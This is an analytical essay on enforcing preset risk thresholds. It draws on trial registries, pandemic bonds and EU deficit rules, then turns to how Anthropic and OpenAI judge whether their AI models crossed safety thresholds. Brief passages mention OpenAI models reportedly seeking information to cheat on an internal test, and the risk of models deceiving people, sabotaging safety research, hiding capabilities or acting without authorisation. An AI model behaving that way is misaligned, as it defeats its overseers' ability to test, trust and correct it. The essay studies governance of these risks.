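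Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five endorsed guidelines that let researchers change their outcomes if they declare and explain the change. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke the guidelines. The researchers had correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes they had specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones, and had added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. Thirteen trials left out a main outcome. Most of the faults concerned less important outcomes, so the 87% doesn't measure how many trials reached the wrong conclusion.

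The journals' response was arguably worse than the original faults. Goldacre and his colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one. Editors at the former said that they used their own judgment about which outcomes to report. *The Lancet* published 80% of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days. (The COMPare team added two outcomes to its own study late on, and declared them, as the guidelines require.)

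The same trial often has both stopping boundaries and registered outcomes, but they are enforced differently. A monitoring board sees the data before anyone announces a result, and its job is to act on them. Apparently no one was responsible for checking papers against the registry, and the editors who received the complaints had already published the papers. A safety framework on a company's website is closer to a registry entry than to a stopping boundary. Outsiders can use it to show that the company broke its word, but this has an effect only if someone checks and someone cares about the violation.

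### Rival theories of consciousness

Even when researchers do not switch outcomes, they may disagree about what the results mean. The Cogitate collaboration tried hard to prevent that. It began in 2018, when a group of neuroscientists set out to test two leading theories of consciousness with help from the people who devised them.

The global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and others, holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain. In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), including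 Dehaene and Tononi, set out each theory's predictions and sorted the possible results into passes, failures and less conclusive "challenges".

Laboratories with no stake in either theory then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for up to a second and a half. For the two kinds of brain scan, the team used a third of the data to refine its methods, registered the refinements, and ran the final analysis on the other two-thirds. Anyone who wants to adjust a criterion could likewise use one set of results to revise it and apply the new version only to the next set.

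*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported results that challenged both theories. The workspace theory had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 electrodes in patients' prefrontal areas recorded both bursts. Ten electrodes elsewhere did, so the equipment could evidently detect the pattern. Integrated information theory did better on timing, because some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did. But the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony between regions there that the theory had also predicted.

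Neither camp gave up its theory. The workspace side's reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, argued that the results had confirmed several key predictions. It added that a study using only clearly visible images could not test the central claim, which concerns the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. The last point is true, but it was already clear from the 2023 protocol, which had reserved that comparison for a second experiment in which people would fail to notice some of the images. The second burst was also an explicit prediction in the protocol.

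Tononi's side blamed sparse electrode coverage. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for synchrony, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The objection had some merit, and the neutral researchers acknowledged the weakness, although blaming the test is a common response to an unfavorable result.

Outsiders criticised the project more harshly. Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper for *Nature* and has a theory of his own, thought the project had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. According to The New York Times (2025), he then helped write an open letter, which 124 experts signed, that criticised the experiment and called integrated information theory pseudoscience.

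Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. They had agreed beforehand how to judge each prediction and had given some predictions more weight than others, but they had no formal method for combining the results into a verdict, which they now say the field urgently needs. No one had agreed what a theorist should do after a failure, either. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), thought it was clear before the data came in that neither theory would be refuted, because the predictions concerned how the brain might carry out each theory rather than the theory's core. He expects the benefit to come from onlookers changing their minds.

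*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further version of the tests, for monkeys and mice. Tononi is again a co-author.

The advance agreement largely settled whether the second burst was missing, so the dispute is mostly about what its absence implies. That much agreement would often be enough for an AI trigger, provided the rule also fixed the action in advance.

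### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After donors responded slowly to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank created a fund to get money to poor countries faster. In 2017 it sold bonds to investors, who received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met numerical criteria specified in the contract. The bonds and similar contracts called swaps provided up to $425 million of insurance cover.

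In *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan explain that criteria fixed in advance are appealing because nobody has to wait for a damage assessment and the decision is protected from political pressure during a crisis. Advocates of if-then commitments for AI make much the same argument.

The bonds' first big disappointment came during the 2018 to 2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, when they paid nothing even though more than 2,000 people died. The Center for Global Development explains that the criteria required 20 deaths in a neighbouring country, and Uganda recorded only a few. Some deaths there may have gone unrecorded.

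Madhav and colleagues defend the trigger by arguing that the Bank designed it for epidemics that spread across several countries, so critics should have objected to that choice rather than to the formula. That distinction is fair, but the choice is hard to defend, because money does the most good while an outbreak is still small, and this rule withheld it until the disease had killed people in more than one country. The rule fitted the 2014 epidemic much better than the next one.

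A separate cash fund partly rescued the scheme, because a committee could spend it on outbreaks that missed the criteria. The fund provided $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the country, including $50 million in 2019 for the larger one.

Then came Covid-19. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- at least 250 cases;
- at least 250 deaths in the Bank's borrowing countries;
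- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- exponential growth in cases across the borrowing countries.

The 12-week wait, counted from the end of December 2019, when China reported the first cases, alone ruled out a payout before late March. The growth condition was not met until the week beginning 31 March, and the calculation also needed data from the following week. AIR Worldwide, the independent firm that did the calculation, announced the result on 17 April, 11 weeks after the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency. On 27 April the fund's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and they had received all of it by the end of September.

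The payout was the most the contract allowed for a coronavirus, with all $150 million from one class of cover and a sixth of the $275 million in the other. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, so the insurance was good value. The Bank also notes that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the conditions were met, which suggests that the money was not so late for them. But reported cases are a poor measure of spread in countries that can do little testing. Madhav and colleagues note the "cruel irony" that places with few laboratories may find it hardest to prove that they qualify.

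The payout rule for the World Bank's pandemic bond may have been so complicated because countries wanted money early and with few conditions, while investors wanted indisputable proof of an emergency that was still getting worse. The growth condition may have been the compromise. Outsiders could not easily check it because the Bank had not made the method and data readily available, and this fed suspicion of the whole scheme. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020) reports that the Bank said in July 2020 it had no plans for a second pandemic bond.

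Critics of AI triggers worry most about whether anyone will act, yet this part of the bonds worked well. Some investors tried to sell their bonds as the pandemic spread in 2020, but none could block the payout, because they had handed over their money in 2017.

### France, Germany and the 3% limit

The bonds had a reliable judge, but their criteria were badly chosen. The European Union's limit on budget deficits was fairly clear, but those who judged compliance were unreliable. Member states had promised to keep their annual deficits to 3% of GDP or less. If a euro country exceeded the limit, the European Commission, the EU's executive, would recommend steps that could end in a fine. The member states' finance ministers, meeting as the Council, would vote on each step.

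By 2003 France and Germany were both running deficits of about 4%, and hardly anyone disputed the figures. The Commission recommended moving both countries a step closer to penalties, but on 25 November the ministers' vote fell short of the necessary majority. Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France* reports that the ministers instead welcomed the two countries' promises to get below 3% in 2005, made some suggestions, and suspended the proceedings.

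The Commission took the Council to court and partly won. In July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the suspension, ruling that the ministers could not put the rules on hold and follow an "alternative procedure" of their own, in the words of Agence Europe's *Court cancels text suspending excessive deficit procedure against Germany and France* (2004). But the court rejected as inadmissible the Commission's challenge to the ministers' failure to adopt its recommendations (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004), so the ministers could still decline to apply the rules.

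All sides claimed to be satisfied with the ruling. The Commission's president, Romano Prodi, said it confirmed the role of the pact containing the rules, while Germany praised its flexibility and France said its budget policy was unaffected, according to Barthelemy (2004), in *Court Annuls EU Ministers’ Deficit Decision*. The day after winning the case, the Commission postponed any new recommendations until the autumn, according to King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*. The member states loosened the pact in 2005, and neither Germany nor France ever paid a fine.

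There was a reasonable case for leniency, since both economies were weak and forced spending cuts might have made matters worse. Prodi himself had called the pact "stupid" in 2002 because it was so rigid. But the ministers were badly placed to judge the case impartially. Although the treaty barred a country from voting on its own penalty, France and Germany could vote on each other's, and any minister might later need the same favour.

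### What AI triggers lack

These few cases can suggest a pattern but not prove one. A measurable outcome was not enough to ensure that people followed the criterion, since the deficit limit had one and so did most of the registered trials. It did narrow the argument, because nobody could deny that a 4% deficit was over the 3% limit. Many AI triggers don't have a measurable outcome and use wording such as "significantly assist" instead.

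An independent judge seems to have made the larger difference. Monitoring boards and AIR Worldwide had little to gain from a particular answer, whereas journal editors were judging their own publications and finance ministers their own colleagues. Under most AI safety frameworks, the developer decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. An independent judge can still be bound by a bad rule, as the Ebola outbreak showed, so the judge also needs some power to act when the criteria miss an obvious emergency.

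Repeated testing helps people improve a criterion when they can tell whether it gave the right answer. Statisticians know how often a stopping boundary will give the wrong answer, because they can calculate what results chance would produce and check their calculations in thousands of simulated trials. Madhav and colleagues recommend testing draft epidemic triggers against past and simulated outbreaks to see when they would have fired. AI developers could similarly test a draft rule against every model since 2023. They would learn how often it would have stopped a launch, but not how often stopping would have been right, because they still have no models known to be catastrophically dangerous.

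## Who decides that a line has been crossed

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), decide whether its models have crossed a threshold. Under the version of the policy that took effect on 8 July, staff draft a Risk Report on the models every three to six months. The two then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The officer also makes the judgment calls about what the policy's wording means.

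Other people could do this job. They would usually know less than the executives, but most would also lose less from a pause.

| Adjudicator | What they can see | What limits their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's executives | Everything the company knows, including results from unreleased models | They wrote the rule and would pay for a delay |
| The board | What the executives bring to it, and anything else it thinks to ask for | Little time, and dependence on the executives for information |
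| An outside evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company can restrict access and publication |
| A government | Published documents, and whatever the law lets it demand | Politics, and a shortage of staff who can interpret the data |
| A watchdog group | Published documents only | It cannot check the tests or the safeguards |

Executives do sometimes decide against their own interests. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had better security controls, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI was then dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face hack, in which its models had reportedly been looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test. It might have been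 less strict if the hack hadn't happened.

Anthropic's executives approve the Risk Report, then tell the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust what they have decided. The trust has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. Approval from the board and the trust is required only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models. The trust can also demand an outside review. Many employees who take no part in the decision could still notice a bad one, because at least 200 see the report without redactions. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously.

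An outside evaluator's independence depends a good deal on the terms of the work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August 2026 Risk Report for METR. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A veto still makes a favourable review less convincing, because readers cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have appeared. About two weeks later, METR published two more reviews of Anthropic on better terms. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers about the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information.

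Unless the trust requests one, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic itself has concluded is over its threshold for automated AI research. If the executives wrongly conclude that a model is below the threshold, they therefore also avoid the compulsory review that might have corrected them.

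The policy sets sensible standards for choosing a reviewer. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also tries to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on work from companies like itself. METR meets that standard fairly well. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is a non-profit funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

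A government can compel a company to hand over evidence. Mowshowitz supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let lawmakers see evidence that the company had kept out of METR's public reports. Lawmakers would still need experts to interpret it, and many of the people who know the subject best work for AI companies.

### OpenAI and the Midas Project

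Even when everyone agrees that a model has crossed a line, somebody has to decide what the rule then requires. OpenAI's launch of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to a dispute over this question.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates models for several dangers and promises not to release a model rated "High" for any of them without suitable safeguards. When GPT-5.3-Codex launched, Sam Altman described it as the company's first model to be rated "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had put protections in place, including safety training, automated monitoring and a programme that reserves advanced capabilities for trusted users (Fortune, 2026).

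OpenAI was more careful in the system card, the safety report published with the model, than Altman was. It wrote that it was treating the model as High but had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI was unsure and chose the stricter classification, so an outside critic had nothing to dispute about the threshold itself.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework requires additional safeguards for models with high cyber capability, to stop the models themselves from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch. The group said this broke California's SB 53, which requires major developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bans misleading statements about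 compliance.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. According to Fortune (2026), the company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the system card. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

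OpenAI's reading is reasonable, because a model that loses track of its work after a few hours is less likely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage, however good it is at hacking. OpenAI may also have meant this all along. But it published the clarification with the model, when it already knew which reading would let the launch go ahead. The clarification also added a second judgment, about autonomy, that OpenAI would make itself.

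The Midas Project could compare published documents, but it could not inspect the safeguards, test the model's autonomy or find out what their authors had intended. California has apparently announced no decision on the complaint.

Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, partly because that party could have written it more clearly. Under the same approach, the stricter reading of OpenAI's framework would have governed GPT-5.3-Codex, and the clarified reading would have governed later models. OpenAI could also have asked someone outside the company to interpret the framework before it had a model to launch.

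### A threshold with a number in it

A numerical threshold might prevent the trouble that vague wording caused at OpenAI. Anthropic has a numerical threshold for automated AI research. The company worries that once AI does much of the work of improving AI, models could pass all its other thresholds very quickly.

Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations. One is that its models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

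- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI's aggregate capabilities;
- it must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, and not to causes such as more staff or more computing power, so that further acceleration looks likely.

According to a footnote, doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply its "effective" computing power by 9. At double the rate, they would multiply it by 81 in a year.

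This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the calculation a step further. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power available for experiments does not change,

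speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √labour

so tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets a range of roughly four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and the remaining ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up from internal models at about twelve times. Cotra notes how well the two figures match, though both are very rough.

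### The August Risk Report

In May 2026, METR (2026), which had reviewed Anthropic's February report, judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

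The next Risk Report, in August, included an estimate of the speed-up. In the public version, the company called AI's effect on the pace of its research significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. There, the company gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

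METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". This criticism is fair because the public statement, though consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, left out the uncertainty, which was more informative than whether the estimate was above or below 2.

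METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

These conclusions are compatible, since the threshold is only an early warning, but they make it tempting to ignore the line whenever crossing it seems harmless. Mowshowitz had predicted in August, in the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, that leading developers would respond to a harmless crossing by changing the threshold or finding another way to disregard it. Mowshowitz also expected them to act if a model was obviously dangerous without technically crossing the line, but wanted them to honour their thresholds in both cases.

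### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second report of 5 November assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For this, METR used embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks. Other reviewers read a finished report, so they can point out a weak argument but need the underlying data to work out a better estimate.

METR supplied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff, examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and saw the company's forecasts for a future model. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or use its unreleased models.

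METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

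Anthropic kept most of the best evidence secret, but METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR about what the secret evidence showed.

Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing this. It had concluded in August that it was below the threshold, so the compulsory part of its policy did not require an outside review. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it let METR publish a less favourable conclusion than its own.

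### Five days in November

Anthropic filed an amended prospectus for that share sale at the start of November, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. On 6 November, she compared the published findings with the policy's wording and concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed". METR had found roughly a doubling and thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing.

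On 10 November, Anthropic filed a second amendment. It had now determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic specified in the filing that it had not based the decision on its observations of current models.

In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Although this seemed to conflict with the filing, Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the card concerned a single model and the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

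The pace-of-progress threshold is still awkward to combine with the policy's definition of "highly capable", because the threshold applies to a company over time and the definition applies to individual models. If Anthropic met the threshold because of models it has not yet built, it may have no highly capable model today. Its next heavily redacted Risk Report might then not require an outside review, even though the company has announced that it met the threshold.

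A prospectus is also an unusual place to settle a safety question. A company can be sued for misleading investors in one, which gives it a good reason to be accurate. But investors may well be pleased to hear that a company's AI is doubling its rate of progress, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to say it had crossed the line as well as a reason to deny it. An adjudicator's bias can be hard to predict when the same fact is both a safety warning and good news about the product.

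### What the number left open

The policy specified a doubling, but reasonable people could estimate the speed-up as above or below 2. The table lists some of the earlier estimates, collected by Mowshowitz, alongside METR's.

| Speed-up | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September |
| About 1.7 | Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model |
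| 1.9 | METR's main analysis, which included more of Anthropic's internal models |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from an indicator in the private August report |
| 1.4 | METR's analysis with other developers' models included |

Some of the spread is statistical noise, since a company makes only a few models a year. Reading METR's interval around 1.9 as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was 2 or more. Under a rule like "act unless danger is ruled out", that would be more than enough to require action. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met "if we determine" that it is, which leaves open how sure the company has to be.

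The rest of the spread comes from choices that the policy did not settle.

Anthropic has to compare its current pace with a baseline, which is the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations "in the absence of significant AI contributions". The policy gives no dates for this baseline. METR's ran from March 2024 to October 2025, by which time researchers were already using AI to write code. If AI sped up progress in those months by just over 5%, a pace 1.9 times the measured baseline would be twice the pace without AI. But the policy specifies the fastest pace, not the average. If the fastest stretch was 10% quicker than the average, the figure would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7. Both adjustments are easy to defend, and they can put the figure on opposite sides of 2.

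"Aggregate capabilities" could mean a score on any broad set of tests. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, on which progress may be faster than on messier ones. The result also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz thinks that the released models alone could support a different interpretation, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace did not change. The more recent internal models make that hard to believe, but outsiders cannot test them.

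When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. It is unclear whether 1.9 or 1.4 is the relevant figure under the policy, which refers at one point to "the pace of AI progress" but does not specify whether that means Anthropic's progress or everyone's.

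METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up and that other causes were more important in late 2025. Its reasons are redacted.

That share would easily satisfy the condition that the doubling be "substantially attributable" to automation. But Anthropic also has to compare its pace with "the rate we'd expect" without much help from AI, and here the share works against a finding. Suppose progress runs at *r* times the old rate and AI accounts for a share *s* of the increase. Other causes would have raised the rate to 1 + (1 − *s*)(*r* − 1) by themselves, so progress compared with a world without AI's help is

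*r* / (1 + (1 − *s*)(*r* − 1))

With *r* at 1.9 and *s* at 0.8, this comes to 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. To reach 2, *r* would have to be about 2.7, which is near the top of METR's interval. On this reading, one could argue that Anthropic was well short of its threshold. Someone else could reply that "the rate we'd expect" means the rate the company had expected beforehand, so the other causes don't need to be subtracted.

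AI's contribution could also be larger than the rise in the overall pace suggests. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI. Anthropic settled part of this question in its July revision, under which the threshold is not crossed if progress merely holds steady, even if the company believes progress would have been far slower without AI.

Under the wording "observe or expect", an expectation can trigger the rule before the evidence is complete, which suits an early warning. But the policy does not specify how likely the doubling must be or how soon it must come. On a literal reading, a company that expected its progress to double in 2030 would already be over the threshold. Forecasts are also harder for outsiders to check than measurements, especially when, as here, the company keeps its forecasts for its next model secret.

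Anthropic's wording let it accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that METR was right about July. The company could defend both of its statements because the August one was about what had already happened and the November one was about what would happen next.

Not all of these gaps were due to carelessness. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy's changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it reworded the threshold during 2026 as problems came up in discussion. Anthropic could still have named a baseline period, an index and a probability in July. The index might have saturated by October, but people would then have argued about whether to replace it, and everyone would have known what it had shown.

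### What the preset line still did

The number narrowed the dispute a good deal. Without it, Anthropic could have told the public in August only that AI was making its research significantly faster, which would have been true at a speed-up of 1.3 or of 3. Because the policy mentioned a doubling, the company had to say whether the speed-up was above or below 2. METR could then compare that answer with the private estimates and show that it was much less certain than it looked.

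The public wording also let people outside the company judge for themselves whether the line had been crossed. Cotra applied it to METR's findings within a day of publication. Anyone who disagreed with her could point to a particular word or figure, such as the baseline or the 1.4. In the dispute over self-replication, by contrast, the two sides were arguing about different abilities.

The evidence surprised people who had followed the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A threshold of 2 must have seemed distant to anyone who held that view, so they had good reason to accept it before they knew how soon it would matter, which is how early commitment is supposed to work.

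The line did not produce a prompt decision. METR thought that Anthropic's models might have crossed it by 15 July, and the company announced on 10 November, almost four months later, that it had met the threshold. At twice the old pace, a company makes nearly eight months of normal progress in that time. An outside adjudicator might not have been much faster, since METR needed eleven weeks with the data and then a week to publish.

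A different standard of proof might have saved more time. Anthropic had already written in the private version of its August report that a speed-up of more than 2x was plausible. If the policy had treated the threshold as met until the company could rule that out, this statement would have been enough to trigger it.

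## What a fired trigger requires, and who can enforce it

A decision that a model has crossed a threshold matters only if the developer then has to act. The developer might have to run more tests, add a filter or stop training all its advanced models. The table lists the main actions, roughly ordered by how much they burden the developer, with an example of each and the condition for returning to normal.

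| Action | Case | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Test more often | Google DeepMind, after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks | No condition needed, since work never stopped |
| Add safeguards | Anthropic's filters on biology questions for Claude Opus 4 | Evidence that the model is below the threshold |
| Limit who can use an ability | OpenAI's Astra, whose advanced hacking skills went to a few testers first | The company's confidence in its safeguards |
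| Withhold a release | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | The model meets the company's "bar" |
| Stop some of the work | OpenAI in August 2026 | Each job meets new security rules |
| Stop training the strongest models | OpenAI in September 2026 | The company has fixed the fault and tested the repair |

Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the chance that it would take unauthorised actions. The reported statement gave no measure of the bar, so outsiders could not tell how far short the model fell.

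A halt needs a written end condition more than the other actions do, because a company can't leave its training runs switched off for years.

The wording of that condition can change what the rule demands. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model reaches the "Critical" level, where it would create a new kind of threat, the company must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, the halt ends when OpenAI has written the standard, even if it hasn't built the protections. OpenAI would still have to build them, because the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. But arguably it could train the model in the meantime.

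A halt can also come late by design. One of OpenAI's two Critical conditions for AI self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have made progress that would have taken about 15 months at the 2024 pace before the condition was met. The other condition, a superhuman AI researcher, could be met sooner, but someone would have to decide what counts as superhuman.

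### How firm the promises are

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their view, a good framework pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard of protection, and commits the company to pausing if it can't reach that standard. They scored every company on every criterion, making 780 judgments in all, and published a quotation and their reasoning for each.

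Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards | 21% | 54% |
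| Governance | 20% | 75% |

These figures cover much more than promises to halt, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. The researchers found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and a company that hasn't defined this can pause or continue without contradicting itself.

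Companies could close much of the wide gap on governance by copying each other, for example by appointing a senior officer responsible for risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and the median score for having one was zero.

### Escape clauses

Even a firm promise to pause may have an escape clause. In its original 2023 post, METR accepted that a developer might continue past its own limits out of concern about less cautious competitors, but wanted the developer to be open about doing so.

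Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency if AI would help defend against it, but only in consultation with governments. The policy's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe.

The 2024 version of the exception was much broader because it covered ordinary competitors, not only rogue states. If another developer passed one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards. It would also publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

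OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI set conditions, including announcing the change and keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The argument for these clauses is that a halt prevents less harm when somebody else is about to cause the same harm. In the earlier worked example, a halt made sense when the chance of danger was above about 2%. If a competitor's model means that a halt would prevent only a tenth of the loss, that threshold rises to about 17%. A company that halts may also lose influence over what the industry does next.

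The reply is that the commitment was supposed to hold up under competition. A company rarely needs a written promise to avoid doing something unprofitable. It needs one when a rival is close behind, and the clause releases it from the promise in that situation.

One company's use of an escape clause can also trigger another's. Suppose five companies promise to pause, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its promise if the others keep theirs. With unconditional promises, an average of 4.5 companies would pause. If every promise lapses as soon as one company fails to pause, there is a 59% chance that all five pause and a 41% chance that none does, for an average of about three. This assumes that companies would keep unconditional promises just as reliably, which they might not. Some would refuse to sign one, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause altogether in 2026.

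Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively. If each company allows itself to add 10% to the existing risk, ten successive releases would multiply that risk by about 2.6, though every company could say that its own contribution was small.

If a company insists on an escape clause, it could at least tie the clause to something that has happened. OpenAI's clause depends on a competitor's release, which outsiders can see. Anthropic's 2024 version also covered a competitor that was merely on track to pass a threshold. Companies can easily persuade themselves that a rival is about to overtake them, especially when the rival's models are secret.

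### Coordinated pausing

Companies would have less need of escape clauses if they could rely on their competitors to stop as well. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way to arrange this in 2023. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
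4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds protections.
5. Work resumes once the model meets set safety thresholds.

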